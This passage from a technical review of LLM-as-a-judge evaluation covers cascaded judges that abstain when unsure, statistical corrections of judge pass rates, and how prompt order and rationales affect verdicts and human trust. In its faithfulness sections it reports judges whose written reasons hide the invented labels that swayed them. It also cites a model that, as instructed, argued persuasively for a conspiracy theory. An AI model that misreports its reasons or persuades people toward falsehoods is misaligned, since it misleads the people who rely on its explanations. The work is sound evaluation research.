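The researchers combined this with a cascade. Mistral-7B judged each pair first. If its confidence was too low, the pair went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if needed. If GPT-4's confidence was also too low, the system gave no verdict. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times on conversations from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement.

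| Method | Pairs decided | Runs that reached 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, taking its confidence at face value | 95% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold chosen without allowing for luck | 61% | 54% |
| The full procedure with three judges | 63% | 91% |

The guarantee held about as often as it should, but the system left 37% of the pairs undecided. How many it can decide depends on how well the confidence ranks the verdicts. If confidence is unrelated to agreement, the guarantee still holds, but the procedure stops early and the judge decides very few pairs. To improve the ranking, the researchers had each judge imitate five annotators, using a few examples of each one's choices, and averaged the probabilities. On another dataset, this cut GPT-4's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095.

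The guarantee depends on the labelled pairs being a random sample of the pairs the judge will face. When the researchers deliberately violated this condition by testing on answers from different models, the target still held in over 90% of runs, but this result is reassuring only for that kind of change. The guarantee also applies to the accepted pairs as a group, so agreement could be much lower on one topic. Agreement is measured against the majority human label, so a judge that makes the same mistakes as the human labellers will pass.

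Referring a case to one person may not settle it. On average, 82% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs the system left undecided, compared with 90% on pairs it decided. Some of the undecided pairs are doubtful because people disagree about them, and these need several reviewers or a label that allows more than one reasonable answer.

Recent results suggest that referring only doubtful verdicts can save a lot of work when the judge's confidence is informative. At Indeed, flagging about a fifth of verdicts for review would catch 71% to 88% of a judge's errors, depending on the check, although Qi and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best. Li and colleagues referred Jev's doubtful verdicts to a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Where Jev's confidence was at least 90%, the two models were about equally accurate, at 94.7% and 94.4%. With a threshold fixed in advance, sending 31%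 of new pairs to GPT-6 Astra gave slightly higher accuracy than sending all of them, at 41% of the price. On two harder sets of questions, matching GPT-6 Astra's accuracy required referring 74% of pairs.

The same study includes a case where referral would fail. Jev judged 200 general answers for false claims without a reference or source. It matched the human labels 53.5% of the time, close to chance, but its average confidence was 91%. The AUROC was 0.498, so sending the least confident verdicts to people would have caught no more errors than sending a random selection. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 were just as inaccurate and more confident.

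A second model may not help with confident errors either, since the LLM judges tested by Rao and Callison-Burch made almost all of the same confident errors as Jev. People therefore also need to check a random sample of the verdicts that the system accepts. This sample also helps them estimate what share of all answers is good, which the referred cases can't show by themselves because they are unusually hard.

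## Estimating a pass rate from imperfect verdicts

The share of answers that a judge passes usually differs from the share that are correct, because the judge wrongly passes some answers and wrongly fails others, and these mistakes rarely cancel out. Judging more answers doesn't remove this difference. Evaluators often report the judge's pass rate as if it were the share of correct answers.

### How far off the pass rate is

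Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. If a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right, the judge should pass 450 of the correct answers and 150 of the incorrect ones. The measured pass rate is then 60%, although the model's accuracy is 50%.

As with the judges of student feedback, the expected pass rate is g × s + (1 − g) × (1 − c), where g is the true accuracy, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. For this judge, that simplifies to 0.30 + 0.60 × g.

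| True accuracy | Correct answers passed, per 100 answers | Incorrect answers passed, per 100 answers | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 30 | 30% |
| 50% | 45 | 15 | 60% |
| 75% | 67.5 | 7.5 | 75% |
| 90% | 81 | 3 | 84% |
| 100% | 90 | 0 | 90% |

Lee and colleagues, who use the same error rates as an example, point out that the direction of the bias depends on the model's accuracy. This judge overstates the accuracy of models below 75% and understates the accuracy of models above 75%. If a developer improves a model's accuracy from 50% to 90%, the pass rate rises only from 60% to 84%, so a gain of 40 points looks like 24. Judges that lean towards acceptance have low specificity, so they overstate the accuracy of weak models the most.

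### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An evaluator who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the formula for the true accuracy. With p as the pass rate, this gives

g = (p − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

For the two models above, the results are (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50 and (0.84 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.90. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

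The evaluator estimates both error rates from a sample of human-labelled answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others, a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. If it marked 5% of the pairs in a large set as similar, the corrected share would be (0.05 − 0.032) / 0.84, or about 2%.

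The correction can return impossible values. If the judge in the first example passed only 25% of a model's answers, the corrected accuracy would be negative, because that judge should pass 30% even if every answer is wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates there were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reported no defects in a set of conversations where people confirmed 23. No correction of this kind can recover them, because it cannot raise a reported defect rate of zero.

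### How many human labels it takes

The corrected estimate is uncertain for two reasons: the judge has seen only a sample of answers, and people have labelled only some of those. Lee and colleagues give its variance as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − g)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + g² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers with only a judge's verdict, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled answers that are incorrect and correct. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side of the estimate. For small samples, Lee and colleagues adjust the rates slightly, so that a judge that gets 10 out of 10 right isn't treated as perfect.

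For the model with 50% accuracy, 1,000 verdicts and 100 labels of each kind give an interval of about 50% ± 10 points. A million verdicts would reduce the margin to just ± 9 points, because more verdicts shrink only the first term. An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 60% ± 3 points, an interval that excludes the true value.

Lee and colleagues describe a case in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. The judge in that case passes 30% of answers, so the corrected estimate is 0% and the interval can only extend upward. For a model with 50% accuracy, the same formula gives about 640 labels. The evaluator may need somewhat fewer by choosing which answers to label. When this judge passes 84% of answers, their rule assigns about three quarters of the labels to correct answers, though the evaluator needs a good guess of which answers are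 correct before labeling them.

It may be better to leave the judge out. If people label 200 random answers and the evaluator reports the share they call correct, the interval is ± 7 points, narrower than the ± 10 with the judge. Lee and colleagues show that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the corrected judge to beat human labels alone, even in the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tested on conversations from Chatbot Arena was good enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

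### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels to correct the judge's pass rate without estimating its two error rates. The evaluator measures how much the judge's pass rate exceeds people's on the labelled answers, then subtracts that difference from the judge's pass rate on the rest. If the judge passes 120 of 200 labelled answers and people pass 100, the judge's pass rate is 10 percentage points too high. The evaluator would then correct a pass rate of 60% on the other answers to 50%.

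A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The evaluator chooses the weight that minimises the variance, so with enough labels a poor judge does little harm. In the example with 1,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled answers, the best weight is 0.52. The formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) give these 95% intervals.

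| Method | Estimate, for a true accuracy of 50% |
|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 60% ± 3.0 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 50% ± 10.3 |
| Human labels alone | 50% ± 6.9 |
| PPI | 50% ± 6.8 |
| PPI++ | 50% ± 5.7 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, with a random sample of labels and a large enough dataset, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that no standard method beats PPI++ for binary verdicts.

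They then tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a random 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. Intervals as wide as Rogan-Gladen's are almost useless for a quantity between 0 and 100. The study doesn't compare these methods with using human labels alone, but by the standard formula, the 41 to 49 labels for each pair of models would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points. The judges therefore seem to have added nothing, even with the best method.

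Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for what a judge is worth. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, PPI++ is about as precise as this many human labels alone:

labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels / all answers))

In the example, ρ² is 0.375, so 200 human labels with the judge give about as precise an estimate as 291 without it. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.2, and preferably 0.4. He also recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition. The evaluator must choose the answers to label at random, and can't reuse any that were used to tune the judge's prompt.

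### Graded scores

PPI works unchanged for graded scores. Suppose a judge gives 5,000 answers an average of 4.1 out of 5. On 100 answers that people also scored, the judge averages 4.2 and people average 3.6, so the corrected average is 4.1 − (4.2 − 3.6) = 3.5.

Rogan-Gladen is harder to extend, because the evaluator must estimate, for each score, how often the judge gives answers that deserve it each of the other scores. On a scale of 1 to 5, that means 20 rates instead of the two needed for true/false verdicts. Lee and colleagues simulated a six-level scale on which the judge overused the middle scores. With 200 labels, the correction removed most of this bias but made the estimates noisier.

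The correction can change a conclusion. In a simulated example from Arawjo, a judge that favours long texts compares two versions of a feedback tool on a 25-point scale. The new version writes more plainly and is actually 1.5 points better, but the judge scores it 0.08 points lower because its texts are shorter. With 15 human labels per version, the PPI estimate of the new version's advantage is 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

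The judge in that example agreed closely with people (intraclass correlation 0.83). In Arawjo's wider simulations with scores of 1 to 5, uncorrected scores produced false findings most often when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because such a judge makes few random errors, so a small but consistent bias towards one version looks like a statistically significant difference.

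### When sensitivity plus specificity is close to 1

The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by s + c − 1, a quantity known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often, such as a judge that passes everything. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the observed pass rate. An error of one percentage point becomes 1.7 points when J is 0.6, and 10 points when J is 0.1. Most of the judges of student feedback had a J below 0.25, despite their high accuracy.

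Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two judges read the reasoning of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether the reasoning was accurate and led to the correct answer. Fiedler took the true labels from the answer key, so a judge counts as wrong when it rejects flawed reasoning that reached the correct answer by luck. This probably lowers J somewhat.

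On law questions, Mistral Large had a J of only 0.14 when judging Gemma. It passed 72.3% of Gemma's answers, although only 33.4% were correct. Using labels for Gemma's own answers, Rogan-Gladen estimated a pass rate of 1.9%, with an interval from 0% to 38%. PPI++ estimated 37.0% from the same labels, with an interval from 32% to 42%. PPI++ is more accurate here because the weight it gives the judge's verdicts falls towards zero along with J, so its estimate comes mostly from the average of the human labels (in this case, the answer key).

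### One set of labels for two models

Labelling every new model's answers is expensive, so an evaluator may want to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. Fiedler tested this by measuring the judge's error rates on Qwen's labelled answers and applying them to both models. These are the results for biology, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma minus Qwen, in points |
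|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Judge's sensitivity | 74.6% | 98.8% | |
| Judge's specificity | 34.8% | 39.5% | |
| Youden's J | 0.09 | 0.38 | |
| Uncorrected pass rate | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

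Gemma was the better model, but the correction with shared labels put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excludes zero. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, gave the same wrong order, with a gap of 21.8 points.

The sign was already wrong in the uncorrected pass rates, because the judge failed a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. When the correction uses the same error rates for both models, it divides the gap between their pass rates by J, which here gives −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33. Dividing by a J between 0 and 1 enlarges the gap but keeps its sign, so sharing labels can't fix a comparison that ranks the models in the wrong order.

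PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated Gemma's lead. Across both judges and two labelling budgets, three of its four intervals excluded the true difference. All four used labels from the same third of the questions, so the errors may reflect one unlucky sample more than separate failures.

Separate labels don't guarantee a better ranking either. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human votes for the correction. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the correction raised the share of trials with exactly the right order from 0% to 37%. With GPT-4.1, the correction lowered it from 86% to 46%, because the small sample of labels added noise. With 40% of the votes, the correction improved the ranking with GPT-4.1 too.

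### When labels can be reused

Lee and colleagues nevertheless have a good argument for reusing labels with Rogan-Gladen. Suppose the labels come from an old model with 90% accuracy and the new model's accuracy is 50%. The first judge in this section would pass 84% of the old model's answers, 6 points too few, and 60% of the new model's. PPI would add 6 points to the new model's pass rate and report 66%. Rogan-Gladen would report the correct 50%, because it corrects the pass rate using only the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which haven't changed. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, Rogan-Gladen stayed unbiased when the labelled answers were easier or harder than the new ones, while PPI did not.

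Fiedler accepts this mathematics and also proves that PPI++, if adapted to share labels between models in an unbiased way, becomes Rogan-Gladen. The disagreement is over the assumption that a judge's chance of passing an answer depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on which model wrote it. Lee and colleagues consider this realistic because evaluators usually keep the same judge and prompt. Fiedler kept both the same, and the judge's sensitivity still differed by 24 points between two models.

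Fiedler's evidence comes from one benchmark with two small models, but tone and padding are also known to affect judges, which makes it doubtful that error rates stay constant when models write differently. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style could break this assumption, and suggest correcting short and long answers separately. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* relies on a similar assumption. None of its labelled pairs compared two human reviewers, and it calls applying the error rates to such pairs plausible but untested.

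Error rates may also change when the same models receive different prompts. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) tested six models with questions about invented films, cities and scientists, using fixed rules and an LLM judge together to detect unsupported claims. On 300 matched cases, a follow-up prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge appeared to raise the rate of such claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral one. A separate rater found a rise of only 2.3 points, which could be due to chance. That rater was also a language model, so the study shows that the measured effect depends on the scorer but does not establish which scorer was right.

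Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and sharing labels only if the values are close. This check catches the biology case, where the difference in J was far too large to be chance. It would have missed a failure on mathematics questions, where the difference in J was within the margin of error. The models were practically tied on those questions, but with shared labels both judges put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 and 5.7 points. The check also requires labelled answers from every model, and an evaluator who has those can use PPI++ on each model separately.

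## What writing a rationale does to the judge's own answer

The reasons a judge writes can change its answer only if it writes them first, because each token a language model writes depends only on the text before it. If a judge replies "Incorrect. The canal opened in 1869, not 1867", it gives its verdict before it writes either date. If it starts with "The canal opened in 1869, but the answer gives 1867", that sentence can affect the verdict that follows.

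### The two prompt orders

In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) compared prompts that differed only in their final instruction. The instructions are shortened below.

| Order | Final instruction |
|---|---|
| Score only | Fill in the evaluation form with scores only. |
| Score, then reasons | Start with "Rating:", then explain the rating on the next line after "Rationale:". |
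| Reasons, then score | Start with "Analysis:" and analyse the example by the criteria, then give the number on the next line after "Rating:". |

An evaluator can use the same orders for a true/false verdict by replacing "Rating" with "Verdict".

When the judge writes its score before its rationale, the rationale cannot affect that score. The request for reasons may still affect it, because the judge reads the instruction before writing anything.

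A judge that answers first may also contradict itself. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, told small judges to reply with one character but let them keep writing. On up to 5.5% of pairs, depending on the judge, the judge gave one answer and then argued for the other. In those cases, a program that reads only the first token would record the answer the judge went on to argue against.

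### Early tests of asking for reasons

Chiang and Lee had ChatGPT rate 1,600 news summaries and 360 conversational replies. They averaged 20 runs for each rating and correlated the averages with human ratings. They also tried an open question, such as "How coherent is the summary?", for which they gave ChatGPT a scale but did not specify the form of its answer.

| Quality rated | Score only | Open question | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
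|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary (1 to 5) | 0.344 | 0.460 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| Factual consistency with the article (1 to 5) | 0.328 | 0.476 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| Fluency (1 to 5) | 0.361 | 0.477 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| Relevance (1 to 5) | 0.353 | 0.324 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Whether a reply uses a supplied fact (0 or 1) | 0.358 | 0.563 | 0.580 | unclear |

(The paper gives 0.725 for the missing value, but it prints the same row of correlations in two tables that use different calculations, so one of them is probably a mistake.)

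Asking for reasons after the score helped on every quality, even though those reasons could not influence the score. Chiang and Lee suggest that a judge that has to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain. That may explain part of the improvement. But the open question did about as well on consistency, fluency and the yes/no verdict, and ChatGPT mostly answered it with just a number. Much of the improvement on those three therefore seems to come from dropping the "scores only" wording.

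Putting the reasons first helped further on coherence and consistency but did worse on relevance. Chiang and Lee don't consider either order clearly better.

### Judges that reason at length

Newer models can write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models with this reasoning switched on and off. The models always chose between two answers from RewardBench, but the maths and code pairs largely required them to recognise the correct solution, while the ordinary chat pairs required them to recognise the better reply.

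| Judge | Maths and code, without → with reasoning | Ordinary chat, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.5% → 70.3% | 64.0% → 83.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.8% → 86.9% | 86.5% → 93.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.1% → 96.1% | 95.1% → 96.1% |

Reasoning raised the smallest judge's accuracy by 19 points on both correctness and quality. The largest judge gained on correctness but hardly at all on quality, where it had little room to improve because it was already right on 95% of the chat pairs.

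On maths and code, reasoning also helped the 4B judge more than a reference answer did. With a reference written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and no reasoning, the judge scored 85.7%. On safety questions, however, it scored 95.3% with a detailed rubric and no reasoning, compared with 87.7% with reasoning and no rubric. Those questions depend on someone else's policy about what a model should refuse, which a judge can't work out by thinking longer.

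In the cases that *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) examined, reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps, but on short factual questions, judges that reasoned usually agreed with judges that didn't. A judge can find an error in a calculation by redoing it, but it can't work out when the Suez Canal opened if it doesn't already know the date. Reasoning also made some judgments worse by bringing in irrelevant considerations.

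Writing a rationale may help stronger judges less. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges with and without a rationale before the verdict. On hard comparisons, removing the rationale made Qwen3-30B's judgments 52% less stable, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed stable or improved slightly.

Writing a rationale can reduce a judge's position bias without making its verdicts more accurate. Villuri and colleagues told Qwen3 judges to answer with one character, but on many technical questions the judges would have started with reasoning instead. The researchers took whichever of the two permitted characters had the higher probability as the verdict. On those pairs, swapping the order of the answers changed 89.7% of these forced verdicts but only 47.5% of the verdicts the judges reached after writing a rationale. Accuracy was close to chance in both cases.

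### What reasoning costs a graded score

Reasoning first also makes a judge's score probabilities less informative. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, judges scored answers from 1 to 9, either directly or after writing a short explanation. Explaining first cut the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score probabilities on RewardBench from about 0.8 points to 0.3.

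Suppose a judge scores two answers without writing a rationale. It splits its probability evenly between 6 and 7 for the first answer, and gives 80% to 6 and 20% to 7 for the second. The weighted scores are 6.5 and 6.2, so the first answer ranks higher. If the judge first writes "clear but rather thin" about both, it may give nearly all its probability to 6 each time, because it has committed to one line of argument. The small difference between the answers then disappears.

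These are the accuracies on RewardBench when the researchers compared two answers by their weighted scores.

| Judge | Explanation first | Score only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Leaving out the explanation raised accuracy by 6.5 points on average. The gain was only 1.4 points when the researchers recorded just the most likely score, and GPT-4o did slightly better with the explanation. Asking for an explanation therefore lowers accuracy mainly for evaluators who use the probabilities.

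Whether an explanation helps can depend on the response format. On the maths and code pairs, explaining first lowered Llama's accuracy from 81.9% to 70.2% when it scored each answer separately, but raised its accuracy from 64.6% to 78.3% when it chose between the two answers directly. The researchers think that direct comparison is harder for a small judge, so the benefit of reasoning can outweigh the information lost from its probabilities.

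The study tested short explanations, not long reasoning, so its results don't necessarily contradict the large gains from reasoning in Qwen3. Unlike the judges in this study, Chiang and Lee's judge did better with reasons. One likely explanation is that Chiang and Lee averaged 20 runs. Each run can produce a different argument and a different score, so the average recovers some of the spread that a single explanation removes. An evaluator who wants both reasons and fine distinctions could do the same, but would have to pay for the extra runs.

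A recorded true/false verdict loses no information when the probabilities narrow, but the narrowing matters if someone wants to use the probability as a measure of confidence. *VERDI* therefore estimates confidence from the written analysis instead.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A rationale is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the judge's answer. A true rationale can still be unfaithful. For example, a judge might reject the bare "1869" because it is short, then justify the verdict by pointing out that "1869" gives no month. Writing the reasons first makes it possible for them to produce the judge's answer, but doesn't guarantee that they do.

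Researchers can't directly observe a judge's real reasons, so they change a detail that shouldn't matter and check whether the answer changes and whether the rationale mentions that detail. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached invented labels, such as "written recently (in 2025)" and "written a long time ago (in 1950)", to pairs of answers. They then swapped the labels and measured how much the judges' choices shifted. Each of the six judges gave a verdict, then a short reason.

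When GPT-4o judged factual explanations, swapping their dates shifted its choices by 30 percentage points, but it never mentioned the dates in its reasons. When Claude 3 Haiku chose between pieces of creative writing, the swap shifted its choices by 71 points, and it didn't mention the dates either. It is sensible to give some preference to a recent factual answer, since one from 1950 may be out of date, but a faithful rationale would include that reason. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already reported that rationales rarely mention such labels.

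Averaged over all kinds of label, judges' choices shifted by 18 points on factual answers and 23 on creative writing. Their reasons mentioned the label 10% of the time on factual answers and 2% on creative writing. Two of the six judges, Gemma and Qwen, account for over 90% of the mentions on factual answers, so the higher rate doesn't show that judges in general mention labels more often on factual questions. A mention also doesn't prove that a reason is faithful. Qwen's reasons mentioned the author's ethnicity on 46% of factual answers, although that label barely affected its choices.

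### False labels on unchanged summaries

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, measured shifts in judges' explanations as well as their choices. They gave five small judges 1,000 comparisons of summaries. In the main experiments, the same language model had written both summaries of a document, with the same content in slightly different words. They labelled summary A as written by a language model and falsely labelled summary B as the output of an older extractive program, which copies sentences from the source. In a placebo condition, they attached credible-looking badges that carried no information about quality.

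The table gives the number of times each judge chose summary A. The researchers shuffled the order in which the summaries appeared.

| Judge | No labels | Source labels | Placebo badges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 920 |

The source labels moved 29% to 49% of choices towards A. The placebo badges moved 21% to 45% of choices towards A for four judges, but moved 23% of Qwen's choices away from A.

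These shifts are so large partly because the judges had almost nothing else to base a choice on. Two people who compared 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges could also answer "tie", but with this prompt they never did. Labels would probably matter less if one summary were clearly better. More realistic cues had smaller effects. Padding one summary or making its tone more confident shifted 4% to 11% of choices.

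The researchers also swapped the source labels, but the results contradict each other. One table shows choices moving towards A and another towards B, so we can't tell whether the judges followed the labels.

Tapwal and colleagues compared the explanations given with and without labels in cases where the verdict stayed the same. They converted each explanation into a vector representing its meaning and calculated the distance between the two vectors, from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). The distances were about 0.75 to 0.81, which they interpret as substantial rewriting. These values are implausibly high, because a distance above 0.5 means that the vectors point in opposing directions, yet both explanations were about the same two summaries. The study also had no control for how much an explanation changes after any small edit to the prompt.

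Their other measure, which is more informative, compares how close an explanation is in meaning to descriptions of the favoured label and the opposite label. When the verdict stayed the same, about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's leaned towards the label, compared with 10% or less for the other three judges. So labels can affect the explanation even when they don't change the verdict, but this varied a lot between judges.

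### Fixing the evidence before the score

The remedy that Tapwal and colleagues propose, Proof-Before-Preference, has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, quoting the passages that support them. It may not give a verdict yet.
2. The notes are now fixed, and the judge uses only them to score each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion.
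3. The scores are added up to give the verdict, and the judge justifies it by citing the notes.

With this method, the source labels changed how often a judge chose A by at most 10 in 1,000. Padding and a confident tone changed no more than 2% of choices. In another test, the researchers showed judges swapped labels and then revealed the original ones. Judges given the ordinary prompt changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, compared with 5% to 22% for judges with fixed notes.

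Most of this improvement comes from ties. The judges called a tie on 82% to 94% of the pairs, which is close to what people did and probably right. But a judge that called every pair a tie would be unaffected by labels and useless for choosing a summary. Showing that the method preserves good judgment would require testing it on pairs with a known, modest difference in quality.

The study also tested a prompt that told judges to consider the same four criteria without fixing any notes. With this prompt, the source labels moved 55% to 71% of choices towards A, more than with the ordinary prompt. The paper describes this as reasoning before deciding, but the printed prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation. The result shows that listing criteria isn't enough to remove the labels' effect, but not whether reasoning about the criteria first would have helped.

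Other evidence suggests that reasoning before giving a verdict reduces the influence of labels but doesn't remove it. When Jayarao and colleagues told the 4B judge that an answer came from a source such as ChatGPT or a human expert, its verdicts stayed the same 91.2% of the time without reasoning and 93.2% with it. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), a model approved or denied requests after seeing an earlier case, and reasoning cut the effect of that case's recorded outcome from 55 points to 38.

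An evaluator can hide source labels, which is easier and safer than asking a judge to ignore them. Length and tone are harder to hide because they are part of the answer, so fixed notes would be more useful for those.

### Which rationales can be checked

A rationale for "incorrect" can be easy to check because it may need only one fact. If a judge rejects the Suez paragraph because the canal opened in 1869, a reader can look up the date. If the judge gives the paragraph 7 out of 10 for being "clear but thin on detail", a reader may agree with both comments and still not know why it deserves a 7 instead of a 6. A rubric with fixed deductions would make the score easier to check.

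A rationale for "correct" is harder to check than one for "incorrect", because no single fact shows that a whole answer is right. The judge would have to list every claim and its evidence. Many judges accept answers too readily, so their "correct" verdicts often need the most checking.

Evaluators can at least filter out empty rationales. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes a test for pairwise preferences that a rationale passes if it identifies a specific error in the rejected answer or a specific strength that only the chosen answer has. Generic praise such as "more accurate" or "more complete" fails. The test covers only rationales for correct choices, so it can reveal judges that choose correctly without giving a good reason.

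A rationale can pass this test and still be unfaithful, since a judge swayed by a label may also cite a real error. That matters less for a factual verdict. If the canal opened in 1869, the paragraph has the date wrong, whatever made the judge reject it. A quality score has no independent fact to support it, so a reader who wants to know why an answer got a 7 depends much more on the judge's stated reasons being the real ones.

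## What a rationale does to the trust of the people who read it

Many people who read a judge's rationale lack the time or knowledge to check it, so they decide from the rationale alone whether to accept the verdict. Even a rationale that accurately reports the judge's reasons can mislead them, because those reasons may be bad.

### Warranted trust

Readers' trust in a judge is warranted when they accept its right verdicts and reject its wrong ones. Measuring this requires both the share of right verdicts that readers accept and the share of wrong verdicts that they accept. In the invented example below, half of the judge's verdicts are right.

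| What readers see | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | All verdicts accepted | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 60% | 50% | 55% | 55% |
| Verdict with persuasive reasons | 75% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| Verdict with informative reasons | 75% | 35% | 55% | 70% |

The persuasive reasons raise acceptance by 15 points without making readers right more often. The informative reasons help readers a lot but don't change average acceptance. An evaluator who measured only acceptance would wrongly pick the persuasive reasons.

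Readers' accuracy can also be misleading when the judge is usually right, because readers who accept every verdict will do well. Researchers often avoid this by making half of the AI's answers wrong, but that AI is then much worse than the ones people normally use.

How much people say they trust an AI can also be a poor guide to whether it deserves their trust. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. People reported greater trust in AI after talking to the model that argued for the conspiracy, though this model was not a judge.

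### Verdicts with convincing reasons

In an early fact-checking experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared language models with search engines as aids for 80 crowdworkers checking claims. The model assessed each claim and explained its assessment. The main problem was that people relied too much on the explanation when it was wrong. The researchers warn against using such explanations in place of the retrieved passages when the stakes are high.

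In most later experiments, a model explains its own answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested an LLM judge at Google DeepMind that checked sentences written by the company's chatbot. The judge split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, wrote its reasoning and called the sentence accurate or inaccurate. Its confidence was the share of repeated runs that reached the same verdict. The judge was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while crowdworkers who checked them without its help were right on 75.1%.

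The researchers then looked at the 280 sentences on which the judge's confidence was 62% or lower, which are the cases an evaluator would refer to people. The judge was right on only 60.5% of them. Separate groups of about 70 crowdworkers saw different parts of the judge's output, and the table shows how often each group rated these sentences correctly.

| What the crowdworkers saw | When the judge was right | When the judge was wrong | Overall |
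|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the judge | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The paper doesn't print the 45%, but it follows from the other figures.)

The quotations helped when the judge was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the judge was right, but hurt so much when it was wrong that the overall gain over working alone could be due to chance.

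The reasoning may have caused much of the harm. On sentences the judge got wrong, showing readers its full output without the confidence figure cut their odds of a correct rating by 54%. Showing them a verdict with no reasoning cut those odds by at most 29%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers don't report a test of the difference between these two conditions, so the evidence is only suggestive.

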